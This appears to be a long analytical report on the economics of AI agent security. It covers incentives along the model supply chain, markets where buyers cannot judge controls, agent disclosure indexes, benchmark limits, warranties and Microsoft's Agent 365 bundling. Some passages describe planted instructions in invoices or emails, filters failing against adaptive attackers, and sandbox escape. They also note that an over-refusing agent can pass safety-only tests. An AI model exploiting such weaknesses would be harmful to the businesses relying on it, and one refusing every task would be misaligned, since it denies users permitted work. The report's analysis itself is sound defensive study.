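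If companies' costs vary, each company added to the supply chain makes a total-effort system, where reliability depends on everyone's combined work, more reliable, because one of them may be able to do the work more cheaply. Each addition makes a weakest-link system, where reliability depends on whoever does the least, less reliable, because one of them may find the work too expensive. If all the companies are identical, a weakest-link system is as reliable as it should be. It falls short when their stakes and costs are unequal, which is likely when a small open-source project supplies the toolkit and a large company supplies the model.

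A toolkit maker that bears little of the loss has little reason to provide audit logs, and a deployer gains less from its own logs if the toolkit's are missing. This may help explain the missing audit logs in Wei's sample of agent projects.

In principle, the retailer could pay the provider to do the work. If the provider did four units, the three companies' combined cost under total effort would fall from $350,000 to $180,000, leaving $170,000 to share. But the provider sells the same model to many deployers, and each would like the others to pay for making it safer.

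### How fee bargaining limits the provider's work

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this problem with one provider and several competing firms that build on its model. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers wrong advice about canceling a booking. Only the firms lose reputation or face fines for such errors. The provider cares about safety because the firms will pay more for access to a safer model.

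The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it separately over the access fee. Next, the firms decide how much safety training to add, and finally they compete by choosing how much to sell. Everyone anticipates the later steps, so the model is easiest to solve by starting near the end.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and b measures how much inadequate safety training adds. The firm's own safety examples number k and the provider's n. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's examples are less relevant to the firm's business. If ρ is 0.5, for instance, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the firm's. The exponent β determines how quickly errors fall as examples accumulate.

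Each firm aims for a total level of safety at which one more example costs as much as it saves. If the target is 1,000 examples and the provider's work is equivalent to 400, the firm adds 600. If the provider raises its contribution to 500, the firm cuts its own to 500. More work by the provider therefore saves the firms money but doesn't make their products safer until the provider's contribution exceeds their target.

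The provider recovers part of this saving through its fees. Suppose it could do $600,000 of extra safety work that would save ten firms $100,000 each, or $1 million in total. The work is worth doing, but if the provider can bargain for only half of each firm's saving, it can raise its fees by only $500,000 in total, so it doesn't do the work. The firms would be willing to pay the missing $100,000 between them, but each bargains alone, after the provider has decided how much to invest.

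With 20 such firms, the provider would collect $1 million and go ahead. In Tsoy's model, the provider may therefore underinvest, but with enough customers it can invest so much that the firms have no reason to add anything.

The type of fee also affects how much the provider invests. A per-token charge (tokens are the small chunks of text that models process) raises a firm's cost on each sale and makes it less competitive, so the provider can extract less from the firm than it could through a flat subscription. The provider therefore invests at least as much under subscriptions as under per-token charges, and sometimes more.

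Competition pushes the downstream firms the other way. When one travel agency makes its chatbot safer, its costs fall and it takes customers from the others. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry, because other agencies have lost them. Firms therefore spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profit. Tsoy's formulas put each firm's safety target about 53% above the level that maximizes combined profit when there are five firms, their products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β equals 1.

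When consumers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful products are also counted, the best target in this example is slightly higher than the one the firms choose, so the firms aren't spending too much. This measure still leaves out the direct harm that errors do to consumers. Adding competitors doesn't always help, because each firm then sells less and has less reason to invest in safety.

An appendix covers the case where the provider bears some of the cost of errors. If a regulator merely moves part of a fixed liability from the firms to the provider, safety doesn't change. The provider raises its fees to cover the liability, and the firms are no worse off. This result assumes that the provider and each firm can bargain over the firm's safety work as well as the fee, which is easier for two large companies with lawyers than for a retailer that accepts standard terms online.

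The model is purely theoretical, and Tsoy limits it to ordinary errors that become less frequent with more training data, excluding catastrophic risks. It assumes that the firms are alike and that access to AI doesn't let one firm drive the others out of business. In the model, the provider's safety work can always substitute for the firm's, as in Varian's total-effort case, so the results have little bearing on an audit trail or an off switch that needs work from both companies.

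### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which requiring the downstream company to meet a minimum safety standard can make the final product less safe than having no rule at all.

The model has one developer of a general-purpose technology and one specialist that adapts it. They first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the product to some level of safety, and the specialist can make it safer. Revenue is proportional to the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety improvement it makes.

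In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and the cost of an improvement is the square of its size. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each contributes 0.25, bringing the product's safety level to 0.50. Each company earns a profit of 0.1875.

If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, the developer can stop investing altogether, because the specialist must make up the difference and can still earn a small profit. The developer's profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's falls to about 0.005. Safety drops only from 0.50 to 0.49, but most of the specialist's profit has gone to the developer.

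Weaker rules can do more damage. If the companies still split the revenue equally, the formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the developer stop investing. With a minimum of 0.38, the product is about a quarter less safe than without the rule. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by ignoring the rule and investing as before.

Rules for both companies can work much better. Laufer and colleagues give an example in which the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1. Safety doubles, and with an equal split each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Promising each other to do more wouldn't achieve this, because once the developer had done its share, the specialist would earn more by breaking its promise. The rules make both promises credible, which may be why some companies ask for regulation.

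In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a minimum standard for downstream firms never reduces anyone's safety investment, though a very strict one can make firms give up on AI. Tsoy attributes the different result to how Laufer and colleagues represent costs, competition and bargaining.

The timing of the bargain probably also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the revenue split is fixed before anyone invests, so the developer can leave work to the specialist without losing any of its share. In Tsoy's model, the provider bargains after it has invested, and a firm that faces more safety work will pay a lower fee. A large bank that negotiates its own contract may resemble Tsoy's firms. A retailer that pays a published price for access to a model is more like the specialist, and has more reason to worry about a rule that applies only to deployers. Neither paper tests its predictions against data.

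### Who may let an agent into an account

Companies outside the chain of sale can also weaken the incentive to invest. Suppose a retailer wants its agent to log in to a supplier's website with the retailer's account and place orders. The retailer spends months setting up the agent for that website, and the agent's vendor adapts its software. The supplier could then block all automated access or demand a large fee to allow it. Economists call this hold-up, and a company that expects it will invest less.

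In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether an agent may use an account. Their model has a user, an agent company and the online service that hosts the account. All three invest and then bargain, and each receives a share based on how much it adds to every possible combination of the parties.

Investing is more worthwhile for both the user and the agent company if the user decides. They can then still get some value from the agent when bargaining with the host breaks down, which improves their position. If the host decides, they can achieve nothing without its consent.

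User control doesn't solve the safety problem, because an agent can still leak other people's data, overload the website or make fraud harder to detect. In the model, the agent company bears the cost of reducing these risks but receives only a third of the benefit. If it could spend $2 to prevent $3 of expected harm, it would receive only $1 of the benefit, so it would decline. Its actual incentive may be even weaker. The model deducts all harm from the value the three parties share, as if they had to pay for it, but some harm falls on people who take no part in the bargaining, such as a stranger whose messages leak.

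Zhang and Xu illustrate the model with invented values. Total welfare is 8.78 when the host decides and 8.99 when the user does, compared with an ideal of 10.90, so switching from host to user control closes only about a tenth of the gap. Welfare reaches 9.86 under their preferred arrangement, which protects an agent's access only if the agent meets a certified safety standard. But at that standard, the agent company might not find certification worthwhile without a subsidy or other inducement.

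In these figures, user control slightly reduces the expected cost of risk, from 0.043 to 0.041. This is partly because the model assumes that a single investment makes the agent both more capable and safer, whereas a real company could spend everything on new features. The argument that user control leaves too little safety therefore depends on the agent company's incentives, and the numbers don't show that giving users control makes agents more dangerous.

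### Duties that fall on people without the expertise

Cloud companies have long published "shared responsibility" documents that divide security duties between themselves and their customers. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) cite examples from Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, including a Microsoft document about AI. But the researchers argue that developers of AI agents often leave security to the model, by giving it vague instructions, or to users who can't fully assess the risks.

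The IBM researchers saw this in two commercial products they tested in 2025. The makers of a coding assistant told them that users who assigned it a task were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The other product, which let customers design and publish their own agents, had few restrictions because its makers assumed that customers would add safeguards before putting the agents to serious use. Two products are too few to show how common such assumptions are, but in both cases the makers had passed the responsibility to people who knew less about the system than they did.

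Product documentation can divide the work in a similar way. OpenAI's approval pause and Okta's off switch, for example, both rely on rules or alerts that the customer sets up. Some of this is sensible, since only the retailer knows which suppliers it trusts, but the retailer is much less able to judge whether a sandbox would stop malicious code from escaping.

Eykholt and colleagues therefore want researchers to provide ready-made security tools, such as a hardened sandbox that developers can add with a simple call from their code. In Varian's terms, this would lower the cost of protection for companies that now find it too expensive, including small toolkit makers at the weakest link. One team of specialists could build the sandbox for thousands of deployers, but each deployer would still have to decide what its agent may access from inside it.

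## Why buyers cannot tell whether a control works

A retailer that would bear the whole loss from a fraud may still refuse to pay the price of a good control, because it has to decide before it knows whether the control works. The vendor may know when the retailer doesn't, or neither may know. The remedies differ, because a vendor that knows its product is good can try to prove it, but if nobody knows, someone has to pay to find out.

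### When the vendor knows more than the buyer

The economist George Akerlof published the classic account of the vendor's advantage in 1970, using the example of used cars. In a lemons market, named after the American slang for a car that turns out to be bad, buyers can't tell good products from bad. They therefore won't pay what a good product is worth, so sellers withdraw the good ones from the market.

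Suppose, with invented figures, that half the agent controls on sale are worth $100,000 each to a retailer and cost $60,000 to supply. The other half are worth $10,000 each and cost $5,000. A retailer that can't tell them apart will pay at most $55,000, the average value of a control. Vendors of good controls would lose at least $5,000 on every sale, so they leave the market. Retailers then realize that only poor controls remain and pay at most $10,000. Each good control would have created $40,000 of value beyond its cost, compared with $5,000 for each poor one.

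If a share g of controls are good, a retailer will pay up to $10,000 + $90,000 × g, which covers the $60,000 cost of a good control only when g is at least 56%. Even above that threshold, good vendors can be driven out. If 60% of controls are good, the price can reach $64,000. A good vendor then earns $4,000 per sale, while a poor one earns $59,000. That larger profit attracts more poor vendors, and once the good share falls below 56%, the price no longer covers good vendors' costs and they leave the market.

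The same arithmetic discourages vendors from improving their controls. A vendor could spend an extra $55,000 per customer to turn a poor control into a good one and add $90,000 of value, but it couldn't charge more if customers didn't notice the difference.

Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, apply the argument to antivirus software. Users who can't tell good products from bad might as well buy one for $10 instead of a better one for $20, so vendors compete on price. Schneier (2007), in *A Security Market for Lemons*, complains that buyers compare intrusion detectors by the number of attack patterns they recognize. By that measure, an agent filter that blocks a thousand near-copies of one attack would look better than one that blocks fifty different attacks.

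Practitioners seem to recognize the problem. The *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy Research Report V1.0* (2020), which draws on interviews with them, argues that products work less well than promised because vendors know more about them than buyers do. But interviews can show only what experienced people believe, not how well the products work.

### What agent developers disclose

A vendor with good test results has an obvious reason to publish them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined what the public could learn about 30 prominent agents. These are finished agents rather than separate security products, so the index covers what a buyer can find out about built-in controls.

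The researchers started with 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to pursue a broad goal through several steps with little oversight and be able to change things outside the conversation. It had to be a general-purpose public product that people can use without software engineering. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 web searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The final list has 12 chat products, 13 platforms for automating business tasks and five agents that operate a browser or computer.

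Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from documents, websites, papers and demonstrations, and a second person reviewed every entry. They did not test the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Eight of the fields concern safety, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them, or 56%. Twenty-five agents had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no public information about third-party testing. The business platforms, which a retailer would probably use for invoices, had the largest share of missing entries, at 66%. HubSpot, for example, reports that its agents underwent a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, but it publishes neither the method nor the results.

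According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the indexed agents operated at frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Evaluations of the underlying model are a poor substitute, because much of an agent's behavior depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

A blank entry does not prove that a control is missing. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed an absence. A developer may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private. One of the eight fields records known security incidents, so a blank there may mean that none occurred.

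Counting incidents would also be a bad way to choose an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, yet it was one of eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. An agent can have more known problems because its developer publishes more or because more researchers study it.

The Index only covers the period up to December 31, 2025, and later counts measure different things. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the time of launch. The review covered models rather than agents, and again the companies may have tested in private.

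Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) covers an assessment of 100 agents under the headline claim that only 11% "survive a single hostile document". The 11% are agents that scored high on both exposure to attack and strength of defenses, so an agent with strong defenses and little exposure would not be counted among them. A buyer who read only the headline would misunderstand what the assessors had measured.

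### When nobody knows

The lemons argument assumes that vendors know how good their products are. Grigg (2008) argues in *The Market for Silver Bullets* that security vendors often don't. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps when a door opens, but neither the owner nor the manufacturer can check that it reduces burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it wouldn't be enough, because one burglar won't find every gap and the next may work differently.

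Grigg admits that the evidence for this is anecdotal. But Anderson and Moore, who favor the lemons model, also accept that vendors sometimes don't know how secure their own software is. A vendor of agent controls probably knows some things its customers don't, such as how many of them switched the product off, but it may not know how many frauds the product prevented.

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research gives a logical reason for this ignorance in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because the attack may simply not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-character password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't prove the password is safe, and nobody can refute a claim that it is bound to fail eventually.

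As a result, new attacks give firms reasons to add controls, but experience never gives them a conclusive reason to drop one. A retailer could pay for a useless filter for years without finding out. Herley's argument is weaker against claims with a time limit. For example, someone with enough data could check a vendor's claim that its customers will suffer half as many frauds next year as similar firms.

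Security buyers may not learn much about whether a control works even after years of use, whereas used-car owners learn from driving whether they bought a lemon. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) describes a survey that Microsoft and the security company RSA commissioned from the research firm Forrester. Nearly all the companies rated their controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely.

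Grigg expects buyers in this position to copy one another. A manager who buys what everyone else buys, from a well-known vendor, is less likely to be blamed when something goes wrong. This may be one reason almost half the AI security products in Zeltser and Yu's catalog are in a single category, though prompt injection is also a real threat that customers want to stop.

### Why the business case is hard to make

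A finance director would normally ask what return the retailer can expect on a control. Grigg offers a simple formula for the benefit:

b = C · p · (S + s − s · S)

where C is the cost of an incident and p its probability. The control reduces the probability by a share s and the cost by a share S. The last term avoids counting the same saving twice.

With the earlier figures of a $1 million loss and a 40% chance of fraud, a control that halves the chance and cuts the loss by a fifth is worth $240,000. But if the chance was only 5%, and the control lowers it to 4.5% without affecting the loss, the benefit is $5,000. At a price of $100,000, the control is worth buying in the first case but not in the second, and the retailer may have no data to rule out either.

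A retailer can't learn much from its own history about whether a control works. If the fraud a control is meant to prevent hit 2% of retailers each year without the control and 1% with it, about 90% of retailers without the control would have no fraud over five years, compared with 95% of those that bought it. A study would need about 2,300 comparable retailers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year by the usual statistical standard.

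Large losses make the estimate even less stable. If 20 of 1,000 retailers suffer a fraud in a year, and 19 of them lose $100,000 each while one loses $50 million, the average loss across all 1,000 is about $52,000. Without the $50 million loss, the average is about $1,900. A control that halved every loss would therefore seem to be worth about $26,000 a year to each retailer if the sample included that loss, and less than $1,000 if it did not.

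When a control prevents an attack, the buyer also can't see the harm the attack would have done. *Models in Security* (2006) calls this security's paradox: the more successful the investment, the less visible its results. A filter records the messages it blocks, but the retailer can't tell how many of them would have fooled the agent, or how many of those would then have got past the payment limit.

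Buyers cannot tell from public incident reports whether a control works. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects failures of AI agents and classifies how each one happened, which can help testers notice a kind of attack they have missed. But it can't be used to calculate how often attacks succeed or to rank vendors, because public reports don't show how many agents were in use. A vendor with ten incidents among a million agents would have a better record than one with two among a thousand.

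### Tests and the attackers who learn from them

Laboratory tests let buyers evaluate a control without waiting for real fraud, but the results go out of date. Published defenses have often done much worse against attackers who adapt to them than in their developers' own tests. Most product tests, such as safety tests for kettles, don't have this problem because nobody studies the results to find ways to make the product fail.

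The model behind an agent can also change. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index let customers choose among models from different providers, and HubSpot's platform selects the model automatically. A control that depends on how the model responds, such as a written warning to ignore instructions in emails, may work with one model and fail with its replacement. A payment limit enforced outside the model is less likely to be affected.

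Researchers have trouble keeping up with new models. *Who Tests the Testers?* (March 2026) used three models from 2024. It took the safety rules that existing benchmarks imply and generated 500 new test cases to look for unsafe uses of tools that those rules would miss. It found more of these unsafe uses than two rival methods did, although all three methods found relatively few in one web-search setting. An agent could therefore score well on an existing benchmark and still do something dangerous that the benchmark doesn't test for.

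A benchmark may also measure capability instead of safety, since an agent that isn't capable enough to complete a harmful task can look safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines this kind of problem by re-running four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models, alongside tests of general knowledge and science. If a retailer's agent looks safe only because it lacks capability, it might become dangerous when its developer installs a more capable model.

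### What studies of ordinary security controls found

Ordinary cybersecurity has had decades to collect better evidence. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies that compare security controls with what happened to organizations under real attack. Eleven came from industry and seven from universities. Its authors have ties to Coalition, an insurer whose figures the review includes.

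The evidence was most consistent for reducing the number of ways into a system, for instance by closing unused network connections. The insurance broker Marsh found that firms that "hardened" their systems in this way were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim. Installing security updates promptly ranked second in the review. Coalition found that organizations running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to claim.

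These results concern work that staff do with systems their organization already owns, rather than products. The review found no "silver bullet" product and hardly any data that would let a buyer compare two products of the same type. The findings are somewhat more believable because most of the companies that supplied the data had no hardening to sell. They also fit Zeltser's point that people's work is hard to package as a product.

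Estimates of how well multi-factor login works, for example, differ widely. This kind of login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Microsoft and Google studied accounts, Marsh studied insurance claims, and the security firms Arete and Cyentia studied ransom payments.

| Study | What it measured | Result for multi-factor login |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Compromised accounts | Risk 99% lower |
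| Google, 2019 | Attacks on accounts | Device-based login stopped 94% of phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones |
| Marsh, 2023 | Insurance claims, compared with firms' answers to a questionnaire | Claims 1.44 times less likely, the weakest of 11 controls |
| Arete and Cyentia, 2022 | Ransoms paid after an attack | 69% of firms with it paid, against 81% without |

The account and claims figures can both be right. If stolen logins led to three in ten claims, a control that stopped 99% of those thefts would reduce all claims by about 30%, which is roughly what Marsh found. Incomplete coverage could also explain the difference between the figures. A firm that protects 95 of its 100 accounts is much safer against an attacker who picks accounts at random, but no safer against one who looks for the five unprotected accounts.

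Other explanations in the review are that Marsh's clients may be larger firms that face more skilled attackers, and that a questionnaire records whether a firm has a control but not how well the firm uses it. In the ransom figures, the firms with a second login step were probably better prepared in other ways, because that step doesn't help a firm rebuild its systems. Comparisons can also understate a control's effect. Banks buy many controls and still suffer many attacks because criminals prefer to target them.

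Differences in size can obscure the effect of security. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security measures to the model explained another 3%.

Email filtering, the nearest equivalent to an agent's filter for planted instructions, had a middling effect in Marsh's data, at 1.56. Firms with backups were no less likely to pay a ransom than firms without them. Firms that were able to recover, however, paid in 65% of cases, compared with 84% for those that were not. The comparison by ability to recover is nearly circular, but it is still a reason to ask a vendor of agent backups to demonstrate a full recovery rather than list features.

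### Visible costs, invisible benefits

Buyers can see the extra work and delays a control causes without a study. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 10,000 invoices a month and a filter wrongly stops 1% of them. A clerk who spends 15 minutes on each of these 100 invoices loses 25 hours a month, and the retailer pays some suppliers late. If one invoice in 50,000 carries a planted instruction, a real attack will arrive about every five months, after some 500 false alarms, and by then the clerk may well have stopped looking closely.

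The manager responsible for the filter hears complaints from the clerk and the suppliers every week, but nobody complains when it stops a fraudulent payment. Similarly, Hugging Face's staff noticed at once when safety filters hindered their investigation, but they couldn't see any attacks the same filters may have prevented elsewhere.

Managers can reduce the nuisance by weakening the control. The review of ordinary security gives the example of multi-factor login. One firm can require it from everyone every day, while another requires it only from a few administrators, on devices that stay logged in indefinitely. Both can truthfully answer yes when a customer asks whether they have it.

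### Which agent controls are easiest to demonstrate

Under Herley's argument, buyers can only check whether a system meets a defined goal, because they can't observe that it will never fail. For example, a retailer can test in an afternoon whether a system blocks unapproved payments above $5,000, but a system that passes could still send a hundred fraudulent payments of $4,999.

The table below lists controls roughly from easiest to hardest to demonstrate. The order is a judgment and would vary with the product.

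| Control | What a retailer can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limit | Whether a payment over the limit goes through | Whether the limit is the right one |
| Human approval | Whether the payment waits for a clerk | Whether a busy clerk reads the request |
| Restoring records | Whether staff can repair a damaged copy of the database | Whether anyone notices real damage in time |
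| Action log | Whether staff can trace a test change back to an email | Whether the log covers a failure nobody rehearsed |
| Off switch | How long a drill takes to stop the agent | Whether anyone raises the alarm at night |
| Sandbox | Whether known ways of escaping fail | Whether unknown ways exist |
| Filter for planted instructions | How many known attacks it catches, and how many false alarms it raises | How it does against attackers who adapt |
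| Checks on other companies' agents | Very little without the other company's help | Almost everything |

Many agents already collect some of the evidence such checks require. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) examines the public documentation of 12 agent systems and testing environments. Eleven capture what the agent's tools return, nine capture changes to files and seven keep structured logs.

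The order in the table doesn't match what vendors sell. Filters are among the hardest controls to demonstrate, yet they are the most plentiful. A retailer can rehearse the recovery of its records, but hardly any vendor offers a recovery product for AI. Poor information therefore can't explain the whole pattern of supply. The lemons model predicts that bad products will crowd out good ones, not that products will be missing, so it may explain the quality of the filters on sale better than the shortage of recovery tools. Vendors can also advertise a filter's daily count of blocked attacks, which backups don't produce, though that count may not show how well the filter works.

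### Warranties and public tests

A warranty could let a vendor prove that its control is good. In the lemons example, suppose a good control lets a fraud through at 5% of retailers in a year and a poor one at 50%, and a vendor promises to pay $300,000 if that happens. The promise costs a vendor with a good control $15,000 per customer on average, which raises its total cost to $75,000. It costs a vendor with a poor control $150,000, which raises its total to $155,000.

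A retailer that trusts the promise would pay up to $115,000, which is $100,000 for the control plus $15,000 for the expected payout. Only the good vendor can make a profit at that price, so retailers could identify the good product by seeing which vendor makes the offer, without anyone testing it.

A vendor's promise to pay when its control fails works only if the vendor knows the control's failure rate and failures are mostly independent. If one new attack defeated the control at 1,000 customers, the vendor would owe $300 million, and a small company would go bankrupt instead of paying. The risk is serious because nearly all the agents in the Index rely on three families of models. An insurer with loss data from many firms might price the promise better than the vendor could.

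A warranty also gives the retailer less reason to keep its list of approved suppliers up to date. The vendor will want to exclude losses caused by bad settings, and the two sides may then argue about whose fault a fraud was. Grigg observes that contracts for security products already tend to disclaim fitness for the customer's purpose. A warranty would be most practical for a control like a payment limit, where the bank's records show whether it failed.

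Public testing can help when the vendor doesn't know whether a control works either. Eighteen of the 30 agents in the Index have a program that accepts reports of security flaws, and some such programs pay for them. Anderson and Moore explain how such payments could measure security. If a vendor offers $50,000 to anyone who can make its agent pay an unapproved account, and many capable people try and fail, an attack probably costs more than $50,000 to develop. An unclaimed reward isn't evidence of security if nobody tried to win it. A company that buys reports of flaws and sells warnings about them to subscribers might also profit from leaking the flaws, since leaks would make its warnings more valuable.

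Independent testers can compare several products under the same conditions. They should measure useful work as well as safety, because an agent that refuses every task would pass a test of safety alone. According to Tech Times, BeSafe-Bench tested 13 agents on both, and none completed even 40% of its tasks while respecting all the safety constraints. Testers would have to repeat the tests whenever the models or the attacks changed, and keep some test cases secret so that vendors couldn't prepare for them.

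Someone also has to pay for testing. If vendors pay, testers have a reason to please them, and certification has the same problem. If one retailer pays for a thorough comparison and the results get out, its competitors can use them without paying.

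## How platform bundling changes what gets built

Bundling means selling several products together for less than they would cost separately. A company that sells agents can pay for controls, and for testing them, out of the price of the bundle. Bundling also gets controls to customers who would never have shopped for them. But a specialist with a better control then has to compete with one the customer already owns.

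### Why software is cheap to bundle

Yannis Bakos and Erik Brynjolfsson explained the appeal of bundling in *Bundling Information Goods* (1999). A software maker can add a program to a package at almost no cost, because another copy costs almost nothing to make. A package also evens out differences in how much customers would pay for each program.

Suppose a retailer would pay $12 a month per user for an email filter and $5 for a tool that manages agent identities, while a hospital would pay $5 for the filter and $12 for the identity tool. A vendor that sells the two separately does best by charging $12 for each, which brings in $24. If it sells them as a package for $17, both customers buy it and the vendor brings in $34. Each customer also gets both controls instead of one.

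The effect grows with the size of the package. Suppose a vendor has 100 features, and each is independently worth anywhere from $0 to $10 to a given customer. If the vendor sells them separately at $5 each, customers buy about half of them, and the vendor earns an average of $250 per potential customer. But nearly everyone values the whole set at close to $500, because high and low values cancel out. If the vendor sells the set for $450, about 96% of customers buy it, and the vendor earns an average of about $431 per potential customer.

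Bundling stops being more profitable when each copy is expensive to supply. If the filter and the identity tool each cost $6 per user to supply, separate sales earn a profit of $12 and the package earns only $10. With the package, the vendor would spend $6 to give the hospital a filter it values at $5.

Microsoft's pricing follows this pattern. It charges a flat fee per user for Agent 365, its product for managing AI agents. It sells Windows 365 for Agents, a closed environment for running them, separately at $0.40 an hour, according to its licensing FAQ. Running an agent there continuously for 30 days would cost $288. Employing people to investigate incidents at night is also expensive. Bundling therefore favors filters and dashboards over incident response, which adds to Zeltser's explanation of why so few vendors sell help after something goes wrong.

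### How a bundle keeps rivals out

*Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (Barry Nalebuff, 2004) showed that a company with market power in two products can protect both by selling them together. Suppose customers value each product at anywhere from $0 to $20, how much a customer values one is unrelated to how much they value the other, and copies cost nothing to make. The company charges $10 for each product. A rival with an identical version of the second product can charge slightly less, take all of that product's customers and earn almost $5 per potential customer.

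Now suppose the company sells only the pair, for $20. The rival can win only customers who place little value on the first product, since anyone who buys the pair to get it also gets the second. The rival's most profitable price falls to about $6.67, and it earns about $2.96 per potential customer, 41% less than it would against separate products. If the company cuts the price of the pair to $16.33, which would maximize its revenue even without a rival, the rival earns only about $2.17. A rival that had to spend $3.50 per potential customer on development would enter the market against separate products, but not against the pair at either price.

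The calculation assumes that the company sets its price first, keeps it after the rival arrives, and refuses to sell the products separately. Microsoft does sell the parts of its suite separately, so a customer can still combine some of them with a rival's control. The larger the discount for buying the whole suite, the less attractive that option is.

In a later paper, *Bundling and Competition on the Internet* (2000), Bakos and Brynjolfsson argued that bundling reduces single-product rivals' incentive to innovate and increases the bundler's. Total innovation could rise or fall, but the platform company does a larger share of it and chooses what to build.

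### What Agent 365 costs inside the suite

Microsoft 365 E7 went on sale on May 1, 2026. It combines E5, a package of office and security software, with the Copilot AI assistant, the Entra Suite for controlling access to systems, and Agent 365. Microsoft raised the list price of E5 from $57 to $60 per user per month in July (Microsoft, 2026). Copilot costs $30 (Heil, *Microsoft 365 E7*), and Microsoft lists the Entra Suite at $12. Agent 365 costs $15 on its own, and E7 costs $99 (Microsoft, *Agent 365 FAQs 13 August 2026*, 2026).

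The parts add up to $117. A customer who wanted only the first three would pay $102 for them separately, so the bundle costs $3 less and also includes Agent 365.

The true figure for most such customers is probably zero. *Microsoft 365 E7 Suite Available* (Miller, 2026) puts the saving at $15, or 28% off the three products that E7 adds to E5. Those figures work only if the three products cost $54, which leaves $9 for the Entra Suite instead of $12, probably because E5 already includes part of it. Licensing School's *Microsoft Entra Suite* mentions a separate add-on for users who have the higher of Microsoft's two basic identity plans, as E5 users do.

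Miller also reports little customer interest in the Entra Suite, so the effective price of Agent 365 depends heavily on what else a customer wants.

| What the customer would buy anyway | Monthly cost per user | Cheapest way to add Agent 365 | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5, Copilot and Entra Suite at $12 | $102 | E7 | −$3 |
| E5, Copilot and Entra Suite at $9 | $99 | E7 | $0 |
| E5 and Copilot | $90 | E7 | $9 |
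| E5 | $60 | Agent 365 alone | $15 |
| E3, a cheaper package | $39 | Upgrade to E5, plus Agent 365 | $36 |

The last row reflects a rule Microsoft added after the launch. Since June 1, large companies have needed E5 or its equivalent to buy Agent 365, according to Licensing School's *Agent 365 prerequisites*. Small businesses need the Business Premium package, and according to Microsoft's FAQ, they also need two further security suites to use the product's functions.

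At launch, Microsoft advertised up to 15% off one-year E7 contracts for customers that bought enough licenses. The full discount brings E7 to $84.15, less than the combined list price of E5 and Copilot, though a large customer might negotiate discounts on those as well.

An independent seller can't win the customers in the first two rows just by charging less than Agent 365. Suppose the retailer values Agent 365 at $14 per user and a better independent product at $20, and the independent vendor charges $8. If the retailer had neither, it would buy the independent product rather than pay $15 for Agent 365. Once it has Agent 365 through the suite, the independent product adds only $6 of value, so the retailer won't pay $8 for it. To make the sale, the vendor has to cut its price below $6 or improve its product.

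A specialist could also build something the suite lacks. If its product restores damaged records and Agent 365 doesn't, the retailer compares the full value of that control with its price. Bundling should therefore push specialists toward controls missing from a platform's package, including recovery, which few of them sell today. The specialist risks the platform adding the same feature a year later.

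For now, Microsoft's E7 suite reaches only part of the market. Miller expects it to appeal mainly to heavy users of Copilot and agents, and advises most organizations to start with a small deployment. At a Microsoft event, a consultant said some large clients were choosing smaller vendors because they moved faster on agent identities. But Miller expects Microsoft to press customers to license everyone eventually, as it did with E5.

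### What Agent 365 covers

According to Microsoft's FAQ, any customer with a Microsoft cloud subscription gets a register of agents, identities for them, basic usage figures and the ability to block or delete an agent at no extra charge. The paid license adds limits on which tools an agent may use, rules that refuse access when a sign-in looks risky, protection against data leaks, and threat detection. The retailer could therefore block its invoice agent for free, but would have to pay for the threat detection that could alert it to a problem with the agent.

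The fee may be small. One licensed person can be responsible for any number of agents, so a retailer whose agent deals only with a manager and a clerk might need two licenses, at $30 a month on top of E5. But it is difficult to know who else needs a license. An organization may break its license terms if unlicensed users benefit from the paid controls, and Microsoft concedes in the FAQ that customers have limited ability to see which users interact with which agents.

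Some agents use the access of the person they work for, while others have their own credentials. At launch, Microsoft fully supported the first kind, as well as agents that work in the background with their own credentials, as an invoice agent might. Support for agents that work with a team under their own identity was still in public preview, the stage before general release.

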